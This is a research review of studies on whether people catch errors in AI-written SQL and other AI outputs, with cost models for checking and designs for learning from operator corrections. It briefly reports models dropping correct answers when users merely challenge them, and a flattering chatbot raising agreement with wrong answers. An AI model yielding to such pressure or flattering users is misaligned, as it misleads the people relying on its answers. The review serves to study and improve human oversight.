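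SQL-LLM's users took 31% less time per question than people who wrote SQL by hand (p = 0.03), but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% by hand (p = 0.08). The accuracy gap is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39 percentage points worse with SQL-LLM to 2 points better. Part of the gap comes from one participant, for whom the system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, the figures are 50% and 64%. The two groups produced nearly the same number of right answers per hour, 4.6 with SQL-LLM and 4.2 by hand.

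The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reported that SQL-LLM raised accuracy from 50% to 75% (p = 0.002) and made people less frustrated. Ipeirotis and Zheng later could not trace those accuracy figures to graded answers. When they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data, the accuracy result reversed. They also dropped their findings on trust and workload because they had no reliable record that the questionnaire had been properly administered. They now interpret the results to mean that the model shifts work from writing queries to checking them, with no sign that the checking protects accuracy. People who cite this study in favour of natural-language interfaces may be using the old numbers.

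Many of the mistakes were silent errors, in which the query ran normally and returned a plausible but wrong result. They accounted for 34 of the 65 wrong answers from SQL-LLM's users and 26 of the 43 from people writing queries by hand. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of SQL-LLM's ten users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also counted Douglas Adams and Abigail Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21.

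Participants were supposed to think aloud, and 11 of them left recordings clear enough to analyse. Two analysts marked each expression of satisfaction or confusion, which Ipeirotis and Zheng then compared with the grades. These are the shares of tasks that people got right:

| Remarks during the task | SQL-LLM | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Some satisfaction | 57% | 65% |
| No satisfaction | 38% | 67% |
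| Some confusion | 31% | 57% |
| No confusion | 67% | 88% |

Satisfaction was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. People using SQL-LLM made positive remarks during 23 tasks and still got 10 of them wrong, though they could all read the query. Some of those remarks were about an intermediate step rather than the final answer. Confusion seems to have been a better warning, but only four of the 11 people used SQL-LLM, so the numbers for it are small.

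Ipeirotis and Zheng didn't record the model's first query for each question, so their study can't show how often participants missed an error or how often they broke a correct query. They also gave participants hints that named the columns to use, and paid them the same whether they were right or wrong. An operator would have more reason to check but wouldn't have those hints.

### A stronger model and harder queries

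In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people tried to repair up to four faulty queries each, with 20 minutes per query. Half of them had used SQL for less than a year. They could use ChatGPT and a search engine for three of the queries, but only the search engine for the other. Most participants had GPT-5.4, and the last three had GPT-5.5.

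All of the queries ran without raising an error. One task was to find customers who had visited only petrol stations that stock their favourite product, but the query returned every customer who had visited at least one such station.

| | With ChatGPT | Search engine only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 43 | 16 |
| Completed | 32 (74%) | 5 (31%) |
| Completed and correct | 23 (53%) | 1 (6%) |
| Completed but wrong | 9 (21%) | 4 (25%) |

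ChatGPT helped many more people finish, and far more attempts ended with a correct query. But people accepted a wrong query as finished in about the same share of attempts with or without ChatGPT. There were too few attempts without ChatGPT to make this comparison reliable, and Sullivan and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions from it. Even so, the higher completion rate alone would make the results look better than they were. Nine of the 32 queries that people completed with ChatGPT were wrong, although participants' median trust in its responses was 6 out of 7.

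GPT-5.4 repaired faulty SQL queries more often on its own than people did using ChatGPT. When Sullivan and colleagues gave the model the task description and the faulty query, it repaired the query in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. People using ChatGPT succeeded in 53% of attempts, or 72% of those they completed. Time limits partly explain the gap, but people also left out information that the model needed. More than half of their prompts about SQL included neither the task description nor any details of the database. Some participants wanted only a hint, because they hoped to learn something or preferred to stay in charge.

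The same tests suggest where a person might still be useful. GPT-5.5 repaired three of the four queries every time but never repaired the fourth. That task involved loyalty points that build up over consecutive months, and the model seems to have treated gaps in the monthly records differently than the researchers' answer did. A manager of the loyalty scheme could say in one sentence how to treat those gaps, without reading any SQL.

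Thirteen of the 16 participants checked their repairs by reading through the new query clause by clause, and 13 ran it to see whether the output looked right. Five ran parts of the query separately. Only three picked out individual rows and compared them with the task description, the check an operator could do most easily. Participants spent a median of 1.3 minutes per task checking, compared with 5.5 minutes working out what was going on.

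### What people look at when they check

People who can't read code rely on the data instead. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Gu and colleagues of how 22 analysts checked AI-written data analyses. Analysts who were comfortable with code read it. Others preferred plain-language explanations, or went back to the original data when they weren't sure where an intermediate result had come from. They used tables and charts to judge both the steps of the analysis and its results.

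Hugie and colleagues watched ten spatial biologists, who study how cells are arranged in tissue, use an AI agent on their own data. All ten checked its work by inspecting images and drawing on what they knew about their samples. The agent produced 75 charts and images, none interactive. One scientist complained that its plots were "not super helpful" and wanted to see the actual cells. Four scientists opened their data in napari, an image viewer they already knew. One needed 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed.

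The maintenance software is a planner's equivalent of napari. If a figure links to its work orders, the link should probably open them in the screens the planner uses every day, where the job history and the technician's notes are in familiar places. A new table inside the chat window would be easier to build but might leave out the detail the planner needs to spot the error.

People may also prefer to check claims with charts rather than rows of data. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to check an article about the film industry against a table of 1,724 films. Participants had an automatic checker, a chatbot, a charting tool and a table viewer. They drew charts for 67% of the claims they investigated and opened the table for 29%. They often used a chart to check the automatic checker's verdict.

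This study does give catch rates, because the researchers had planted true and misleading claims in the article:

| | Participants | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims identified | 15 of 29 | 12 of 29 |
| True claims accepted | 42 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

Participants caught about 52% of the misleading claims and wrongly rejected about 7% of the true ones, which gives a d' of roughly 1.5. They could tell misleading claims from true ones fairly well, but needed a lot of evidence before rejecting one. Their confidence averaged more than 6 out of 7, even though they missed nearly half of the misleading claims.

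Most of the misses came from a single claim: dramas had the highest average rating, so audiences universally prefer serious stories. The first part was correct, and a chart of the ratings would only have confirmed it. Most participants were also experienced with charts, and one who found them too demanding relied on the AI tools instead. Operators with little practice drawing charts would probably need the interface to offer a suitable one.

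### What knowledge of the work can catch

None of these studies showed operators wrong answers about their own work and counted how many they caught. The study of biologists came closest. The biologists knew their data well, one was a clinical pathologist, and two rated their comfort with coding at 1 out of 5. But their data had no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the agent's errors they missed. The benefit of knowing the work is therefore still partly inferred.

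Experience should help most with figures that are far too high or too low, because a sense of what is normal catches only errors larger than the figure's usual variation. If a large plant usually has between 30 and 50 overdue jobs, a query without the "open" condition might return 6,000, and any planner would reject it. But a query that missed the pumps entered as "centrifugal pump" might return 36 instead of 40, which is still within the usual range.

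People who know the individual records can catch smaller errors if the interface shows those records. A count of 39 authors named Adam looks as plausible as a count of 21, but a bookseller who saw Douglas Adams on the list would know at once that something was wrong.

On the same question, six participants left out Adam-Troy Castro because they followed the task's hint literally and searched for the exact name "Adam". A list of the counted authors can't reveal this kind of omission.

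Questions with "all" or "only" in them are difficult for a similar reason. Suppose the planner asks which pumps have had all their jobs closed, and the query finds pumps with at least one closed job. It returns P3 and cites W4, which is closed. P3 also has an open job, W5, which proves the answer wrong, but the query didn't select it. A planner would catch the error if they remembered W5 or could see all of P3's jobs. The interface could therefore show the full job history of each pump in the answer, at least when the list is short.

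Expert knowledge can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hugie and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these matched their own initial errors. A planner who has forgotten about P2 could be misled in the same way, because they would expect a count of one late pump.

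## Do operators check answers during ordinary work?

In most experiments on catching errors, the participants' main task was to judge answers, and a large share of the answers were wrong. During ordinary work, a planner who asks how many North pumps are late mainly wants to send out a crew, may be in a hurry, and has probably seen the system give correct answers for weeks. Under those conditions, people may not look at the evidence at all, however well the interface presents it.

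### Machines that are nearly always right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students watch gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the few events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of them. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

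The missing alerts resemble the query that leaves out P2. A planner who reads the work-order list every morning would see P2's late job, but may stop opening the list once the chatbot supplies the count.

Rare errors are also harder to catch when people do look. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that people could still tell tools from other objects (discrimination, d') but needed more evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold, c).

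Reading a count of pumps is quite different from searching a picture, so the 30% figure doesn't predict the rate for operators. The effect probably goes in the same direction, though, so operators on a normal shift are likely to catch a smaller share of errors than participants in most experiments.

### When a check is worth its cost

Skipping a check can also be a sensible decision. A check pays when

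p · r · L > k

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, r is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, a check reveals 60% of errors, a missed error costs £200 and a check takes £2 of the planner's time:

| Situation | p | r | Expected saving | Cost of check | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
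| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.6 | £2.40 | £2.00 | Yes |
| Half as many errors | 0.01 | 0.6 | £1.20 | £2.00 | No |
| Half as many errors, records beside the figure | 0.01 | 0.6 | £1.20 | £0.50 | Yes |
| Omission error, checked only against its source records | 0.02 | 0 | £0.00 | £2.00 | No |

A better model can therefore make checking a waste of time, unless the interface also makes checks quicker. The last row is more worrying because source records can't reveal an omission error, so opening them for that purpose is never worthwhile, however large the loss.

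The rule overstates the value of checking because it ignores false alarms. If the planner at first rejects 20% of right answers and spends £5 of time on each before accepting it, false alarms add £0.98 to the cost per answer (0.98 × 0.2 × £5). The net saving in the first row then drops to £1.42, which no longer covers the cost of the check.

The person who checks an answer may not bear the loss if it is wrong. The two-minute check takes up the planner's own time, but the £200 loss comes out of the plant's budget, so a planner who skips the check may be making the right choice from their own point of view.

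Operators also have to guess the error rate, p, and their experience can mislead them. Suppose an operator asks twenty questions a shift, 1% of the answers are wrong, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error 60% of the time. An operator who checks every answer finds an error about every eight shifts. One who checks a tenth of the answers finds an error about every 83 shifts, or roughly four months of work, so the system seems almost perfect to them.

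A confidence signal can help by showing which answers are more likely to be wrong. If a quarter of the answers contain half of the errors, as in the clinical test of doubt scores, an average error rate of 2% becomes 4% among the doubtful answers and about 1.3% among the others. With the other figures unchanged, a check saves £4.80 on a doubtful answer and £1.60 on any other, so a check costing £2 is worthwhile only for the doubtful answers.

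### Do people respond to costs and error rates?

The experimental basis for this rule is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

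In the first experiment, the highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference on the small and medium ones. This fits the rule, because solving a small maze takes about as little effort as following the highlighted line, while on a large maze following the line is much easier than finding the way out.

In other experiments in the series, people relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow, for example as a highlighted route instead of a written list of turns, and also when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more for harder mazes.

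This suggests that showing the planner source records should change their behaviour most when the answer takes a lot of work to find by hand but the records take seconds to read. An answer about late pumps at a large site would fit, provided the list is short. A dispatch total based on forty thousand records takes a lot of work both to calculate and to check, so the planner probably wouldn't read a plain list of them.

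The AI was wrong a fifth of the time in these mazes, so the results support the parts of the rule about effort and reward but provide little evidence about rare errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate. Their 577 participants saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

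| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool alone decided success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

As errors rose, bids fell by only $0.06, while the value in the last column fell by $0.20. The comparison is rough because participants wrote the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Still, people seem to adjust too little to an error rate, even when they have just seen it.

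Failures on simple diagrams didn't reduce people's bids to use the tool significantly more than failures on complex ones. A planner who sees the system miscount two pumps may therefore become no warier than one who sees it fail on a difficult forecast. But the experiment measured willingness to use a tool, and a person can keep using a tool while checking everything it produces.

### Who checks, and how

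In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions and showed each person the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and people could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers.

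An average checking rate is hard to interpret. A rate of 40% could mean that all operators check the answers they doubt, or that two in five operators check every answer and the rest check none. In the second case, errors shown to operators who don't check get through however good the evidence is, and a better source panel might help only those who were already careful.

Checking ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people started from the chatbot's answer and accepted it once they found one source that agreed. The questions were also deliberately tricky, and online sources conflicted. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, although a second model may share the first one's mistakes.

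Half of the participants had a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjusting for other factors. The estimate is imprecise, but a plant has little reason to take the risk, because operators don't need a warm tone to use an answer such as a count of late pumps.

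Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. When people checked an answer, they nearly always went to a source without using the chatbot's links. A planner would probably do the same and open the maintenance software directly, which is another reason to link figures to that software.

These checking rates are probably higher than they would be at work. The search button was a strong hint to check, correct answers earned a small bonus, and people knew the extension was recording them. Most invitees dropped out when they learned they had to install it. In the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked only about a tenth of the answers.

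How easily people can reach a source affects what kind of checking they do. In He and Liu (2026), *Seeing to Think?*, 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with an AI assistant that cited web pages. They had to cite at least four sources, and the assistant showed them about 26 on average. The researchers compared four ways of presenting those sources:

| Design | Sources opened per person | Total reading time per person |
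|---|---|---|
| Folded list that opens with a click | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Preview on hovering over a citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| List below each answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar next to the matching text | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

People hovered over sources far more often than they clicked on them. In every design, they opened fewer than one source per round of conversation on average, even though the task required them to use sources. The preview made it so easy to glance at a source that few people went further.

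A short extract from a web article may leave out the sentence that contradicts the answer. A work order is much shorter, and a preview that shows "W4, pump P3, closed" has everything the planner needs to spot the missing filter, so hovering may be enough to check a database answer. However, He and Liu planted no errors, so their experiment can't show which design helps people catch more of them.

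Researchers often measure whether people relied on an AI's answer without measuring whether they checked it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence relevant to AI systems that people reasonably take to speak for an organisation, as planners would with their own plant's chatbot. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine whether people verified the answers, and two whether people were sceptical in the first place. The effect of showing an employer's name on the screen is largely unstudied, although the name might well reassure people.

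The review also found weak and mixed evidence for general warnings, the easiest measure for an organisation to adopt. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. A plant could replace its standing disclaimer with a sentence such as "Counts may leave out equipment with an unusual type name", so that the planner knows what to check.

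### Evidence from workplaces

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, tested an assistant for staff who use its old asset-management software. Mercier, de Costa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations*, report that median task time among nine users fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes and their average confidence rose from 2.9 to 4.0 out of 5. The assistant answered questions about manuals, procedures and the structure of the database, such as which table stores work requests, but it didn't count live work orders.

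In the pilot, the system's answers linked to source pages and to the relevant screens in the software. Mercier and colleagues report that users said they trusted the system more when these links were consistently available, but they do not report how often users opened them. The pilot also had no deliberately planted errors and no measure of how many errors users caught. Greater confidence and faster work would be good news if users were checking answers more quickly, but could also mean that users had stopped checking.

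The links to screens are still a sensible feature, because they reduce the cost of a check, k.

A simulation with doctors comes closer to measuring how often professionals catch errors. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, had 20 primary care doctors review model-written replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of those errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

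The reviewers were experts working in their own field, and errors weren't rare, since more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong. The result doesn't transfer directly to database figures, because the drafts were messages and the patients were simulated, so no patient could be harmed. But if a planner's check also caught only a third of errors, the expected saving in the first example would fall from £2.40 to £1.33, less than the £2 the check costs.

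### Making people pause

If people don't check by choice, the interface could make them. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people and makes them think before they continue, for example by having them wait or answer a question. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), these functions led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions from an AI but also fewer right ones. That looks at least partly like a higher threshold for accepting suggestions. People also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

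Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two forcing prompts on AI-written plans. Each of 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed there, usually from a list of options. Another group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

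The assumptions prompt had the lowest rate of overreliance, and the what-if prompt had the highest. The difference between these two was statistically significant, but no prompt differed significantly from the control. The paper's abstract presents the assumptions prompt as the most effective way to reduce overreliance. That matches the ranking, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the prompt was proven to work better than no prompt.

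The paper's own adjusted analysis makes the result harder to interpret. It uses a statistical model to allow for differences between people and tasks, and puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order for accuracy:

| Group | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions prompt | 1 | 33% |
| Both prompts | 2 | 42% |
| No prompt | 3 | 52% |
| What-if prompt | 4 | 58% |

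The model probably swapped right and wrong judgments. In the unadjusted data, people were less accurate on tasks with planted errors, and the model reverses that too. If it did swap the judgments, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% without any prompt. Even then, the evidence for a difference would be mixed, because one test gives p = 0.002 and another, which corrects for comparing several groups, gives p = 0.33. Someone needs to rerun the analysis before a plant relies on it.

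People's impressions were again a poor guide to accuracy. They rated the two prompts together as the most helpful for giving feedback, but the group given both was no more accurate than the group given only the assumptions prompt.

The assumptions prompt is still appealing for database answers because it could expose an omission error. A planner who has to choose what the system assumed about pumps might see the option "their type is exactly 'pump'" and remember that people also enter pumps under other types. GPT-4o wrote the options in the experiment, but for database answers a program should take them from the conditions in the query.

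Prompts that ask operators to check an answer take time, which is a reason to use them sparingly. If each prompt takes 20 seconds, twenty questions a shift would add almost seven minutes, nearly all of it spent on right answers. Operators would probably learn to click through without checking. It seems better to require the prompt only when the answer is doubtful or will trigger something expensive, such as shutting down a pump.

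### Logs, spot checks and planted errors

Logs of what operators do are better evidence of checking than trust ratings, which can't show an organisation whether its operators are checking. The Ontario assistant logs search scores, citations, response times and the amount of text processed, which helps engineers tune the system. To study checking, it would also need to log whether operators opened the records, how long they looked at them and whether they then accepted the figure. Managers should probably use such logs to improve the interface rather than to rank staff, or people will open records just so that the log shows they did.

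Logs alone can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows which of the logged answers were wrong. Spot checks provide some of this information. A specialist takes a random sample of answers, works them out independently and compares the results. If none of 300 answers is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no errors in a sample that size only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The specialist shouldn't start from the source records, because that would hide omission errors again.

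Spot checks give a good estimate of how often answers are wrong, but a poor one of how often operators catch the errors. A sample of 200 answers with an error rate of 2% would contain about four errors, too few to estimate the catch rate. An organisation can estimate it better by planting errors itself. If operators rejected 18 of 30 planted errors, their catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%.

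An interface could plant errors among the answers, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted errors may also help operators stay alert. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to correct people's threshold for reporting rare targets failed. A short burst of practice, in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they had been right, improved the threshold, and the improvement lasted when targets became rare again.

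For planners, that suggests a few minutes of practice on old questions with planted errors, perhaps once a week. This would be safer than putting false figures into live work, where a crew might act on one before anyone explained that it was false. If an organisation does put errors into live answers, the interface should reveal each one as soon as the planner accepts or rejects the answer. It should also make clear that the error was planted, because Anthis and colleagues found that people became less willing to use a tool after seeing it fail. The planted errors should include missing records as well as wrong ones, or the catch rate will look better than it is. None of this evidence comes from people who query databases, so a plant would have to measure whether the practice helps.

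### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

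The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that only counts late work orders probably falls outside both groups, but one that helps triage emergency patients or serves as a safety component in the electricity supply could be covered from December 2027.

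## What should happen after an operator corrects an answer?

When a planner overrides a wrong count of late pumps, the crew goes to the right place that morning. The next person to ask may still get the wrong count, because overriding an answer doesn't change the query, the definitions or the data behind it. Designers of an interface that accepts corrections therefore have to decide whether each correction should apply only to that answer or also to later ones.

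### The answer, the rule or the record

A correction can apply to the answer on the screen, to later answers to similar questions, or to a record in the database. The pump example has a case of each:

| What the planner notices | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| W4, a closed job, is in the count | The query has no "open" filter | The query behind this answer |
| A job waiting for parts is in the count | The plant never agreed what "overdue" means | The shared definition |
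| P2 is missing | Someone typed its type as "centrifugal pump" | The asset record |

The planner can usually settle the first case alone. A new definition of "overdue" affects colleagues. A safety manager, for example, may want to count jobs waiting for parts because those pumps are still faulty. A change to the asset record affects every program that reads it. If the stores software uses the type to order seals, "centrifugal pump" may be the better entry, and the plant should then add it to the list of types that count as pumps instead of changing the record.

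The same complaint can also have different causes. The planner might write "P2 shouldn't be on this list" because the crew finished W3 last night without closing it in the software. The query and the definition would then be right, and only the record would be out of date. A system that changed how it writes queries in response to the complaint might keep leaving P2 out, even after the pump breaks down again. It seems worth asking the planner why P2 shouldn't be listed before changing anything.

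### Turning a complaint into a new query

People have long been able to correct a query in ordinary words, but early systems used these corrections poorly. *Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) introduced SPLASH, a dataset made by showing people a question and an explanation of a wrong query, then asking them what to change. The best model produced the right query 25.1% of the time, compared with an estimated 81.5% for people. *NL-EDIT* (2021) turned such comments into edits to the original query.

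Later models follow instructions much better. Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, tested GPT-4o on BIRD questions. It answered 35% correctly at first and 92% after feedback. But the "expert" giving the feedback was another copy of GPT-4o that had the correct SQL and could keep commenting until the query was right or the conversation reached 25 steps. The result is evidence that a model can use good feedback, but it doesn't show whether planners can supply it.

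A busy planner may write only "Are you sure?" without saying what seems wrong. On short factual questions, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such empty challenges made models abandon right answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that an empty challenge can help if the model can reason before it replies. Neither result comes from database queries.

Supplying a figure could be worse, because *Not One Belief* also found that when a user proposes an answer, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the proposed answer itself. A planner who writes "it should be 5" might get a query that returns 5, regardless of what it counts. Writing "closed jobs shouldn't count" is safer because the model can compare that statement with the query. No one knows how often operators turn correct database answers into wrong ones this way, and Ipeirotis and Zheng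 recommend that future studies log it.

### Remembering the correction

Once the planner accepts a corrected query, the system can store it with the question and show the pair to the model when a similar question comes in. Urban, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Past User Feedback for More Accurate Text-to-SQL*, tested this with simulated conversations. They used 70% of the questions in three datasets as history and the rest as new questions. For each new question, a search found similar old ones, and a model chose which of their lessons to use. These are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

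| Dataset | Accuracy without history | Gain from stored pairs | Gain from pairs and summaries of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 44.0% | 4.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Fiben, on company finances | 34.2% | 5.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Amazon's internal benchmark | 12.8% | 9.2 points | 14.9 points |

The paper's headline gain of 14.9 calls for some caution. Elsewhere the paper reports 19.9% accuracy with stored pairs on the same benchmark, which would be a gain of 7.1 points instead of 9.2.

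Feedback summaries without the stored queries could make answers less accurate. On Fiben, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 23.3% to 13.7% with them. Comments are often too specific to reuse. Urban and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the system to group by order number and count the items, which is right for a question about items per order but misleading for many others. Similarly, applying "only count open jobs" to "how many jobs did we finish last month?" would give the wrong answer.

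Cook and colleagues also found that accuracy on new questions rose from 34.1% to 47.0% with stored pairs. It rose from 32.4% to 51.3% with a fuller version that also stored lessons, parts of queries and facts about the database, and let the model reason about what to look up.

The results for old questions are more worrying. When Cook and colleagues asked the same questions again without the expert, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.4% with stored pairs and from 91.3% to 81.7% with the fuller memory. Even with the fuller memory, the system lost about a tenth of its correct answers, although it had stored the correct queries. A planner who corrects the pump count on Monday will expect it to be right on Tuesday. When a question is repeated, the system should probably run the stored query unchanged, as Genie can, instead of having the model write it again.

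Reusing past corrections sometimes improves accuracy only slightly. In *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model a memory of earlier repairs. Compared with repairing each query from scratch, this raised accuracy from 66.3% to 69.8% on Spider and from 47.4% to 48.4% on BIRD, where the evidence for any gain is weaker. Repairs from the same database helped most consistently, so a plant's own corrections may help it more than a large collection from elsewhere.

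### Good corrections in the wrong place

Reusing a valid correction can break a query that was already right. *MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an old correction that counted each customer once, left out customers without orders and left out inactive customers. A new query needs only the first change, so a system that copies all three drops customers who belong in the answer.

MIRA splits each old correction into separate repairs. It then looks in the current query and database for signs of the same fault, and adapts only the repairs that fit. Liu and colleagues compared it with other systems, including MAGIC, which condenses past errors into general guidelines, and TK-Boost, which they had to adapt because it normally works inside a text-to-SQL system. The test had 655 wrong queries and 1,130 right ones. The last two columns apply the same rates to 1,000 answers of which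 5% are wrong:

| System | Wrong queries repaired | Right queries broken | Repaired per 1,000 answers | Broken per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 261 | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| MAGIC | 247 | 80 | 19 | 67 |
| TK-Boost, adapted | 239 | 178 | 18 | 150 |

All three systems improved accuracy in the test, where more than a third of the first queries were wrong. At an error rate of 5%, only MIRA would still help, and below about 4%, it too would break more queries than it repaired. The true rates could differ, since the errors that remain in a better system are probably harder to fix. But a plant that upgrades its model should test again whether its stored corrections still help.

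The check against the database matters a good deal. With it, MIRA repaired 42 of 371 queries and broke 3. When Liu and colleagues replaced the check with a judgement of similarity, MIRA repaired 40 and broke 14.

### Learn at once or wait for a review?

The corrections in MIRA's store came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were all correct. Operators will sometimes make mistakes, and people disagree about whether a system should use unreviewed corrections.

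Learning from a correction at once can spare the next shift an error that a colleague has already fixed. People may also stop sending corrections if nothing seems to change. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes a company chatbot with over 300 weekly users, who can add example queries and knowledge of their field. *FD-NL2SQL* (Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cancer researchers that goes further. An expert accepts, edits or rejects each query, and the approved ones become examples for later questions. The system also makes variants of each approved query by changing one detail, such as a column or a threshold, and has a model write a matching question for each variant. It keeps a variant if the query runs and returns at least one row.

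That test is weak, because most queries with silent errors also return rows. If a planner approved a query that looks for exactly "pump", the system could produce versions for South or for another date, all with the same fault. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report better accuracy than ordinary prompting, but they don't isolate the effect of experts' feedback.

Mistaken approvals reduce the benefit. When Urban and colleagues simulated users who gave one round of feedback and then accepted whatever came back, the gain from stored pairs on BIRD fell from 4.5 points to 1.4. The remaining gain is somewhat reassuring, but every accepted query had benefited from a comment by a model that knew the right answer. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), on agents' memories of conversations, explains that a wrong entry is hard to filter out later because it is just as relevant and recent as a right one.

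The case for reviewing operators' rejections is stronger when the model rarely makes errors, because most of the answers they reject may then be right. Some operators would look again and withdraw the complaint, but a system that learned from every rejection would in that case learn mostly from operators' mistakes.

Review has its own cost, since a good correction does nothing while it waits. Suppose a review takes D days and catches every mistaken correction, while a mistaken correction that goes live at once lasts T days before anyone notices. If a day of either error does equal harm, learning at once is better when the share of good corrections is above

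T / (T + D)

If T is 30 days and review takes three days, skipping review is better only when more than 91% of corrections are good. If the data owner takes 60 days to review them, the threshold falls to 33%. A plant that can't staff the review may therefore do better without it, at least for corrections that are easy to undo.

*GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) describes a system that lets an operator try a correction before it affects other users. In the paper's example, an analyst at a company that owns sports teams complains that a query covers all teams and not just "our" teams. The system proposes three edits to its stored examples and instructions. The analyst picks some and immediately sees a new query, but the edits stay in a test area until the system has rerun a set of known questions and a person has approved the change. Engineers used to make these edits by hand, which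 Maamari and colleagues found unsustainable. They give no figures for how many edits pass or how much accuracy improves.

For the pumps, the planner could get a corrected count immediately, labelled as a personal correction, while the maintenance manager reviews the rule for everyone else. The known questions need to include some whose answers the new rule could make wrong. A rule to count only open jobs would pass every test if none of the tests covered closed jobs.

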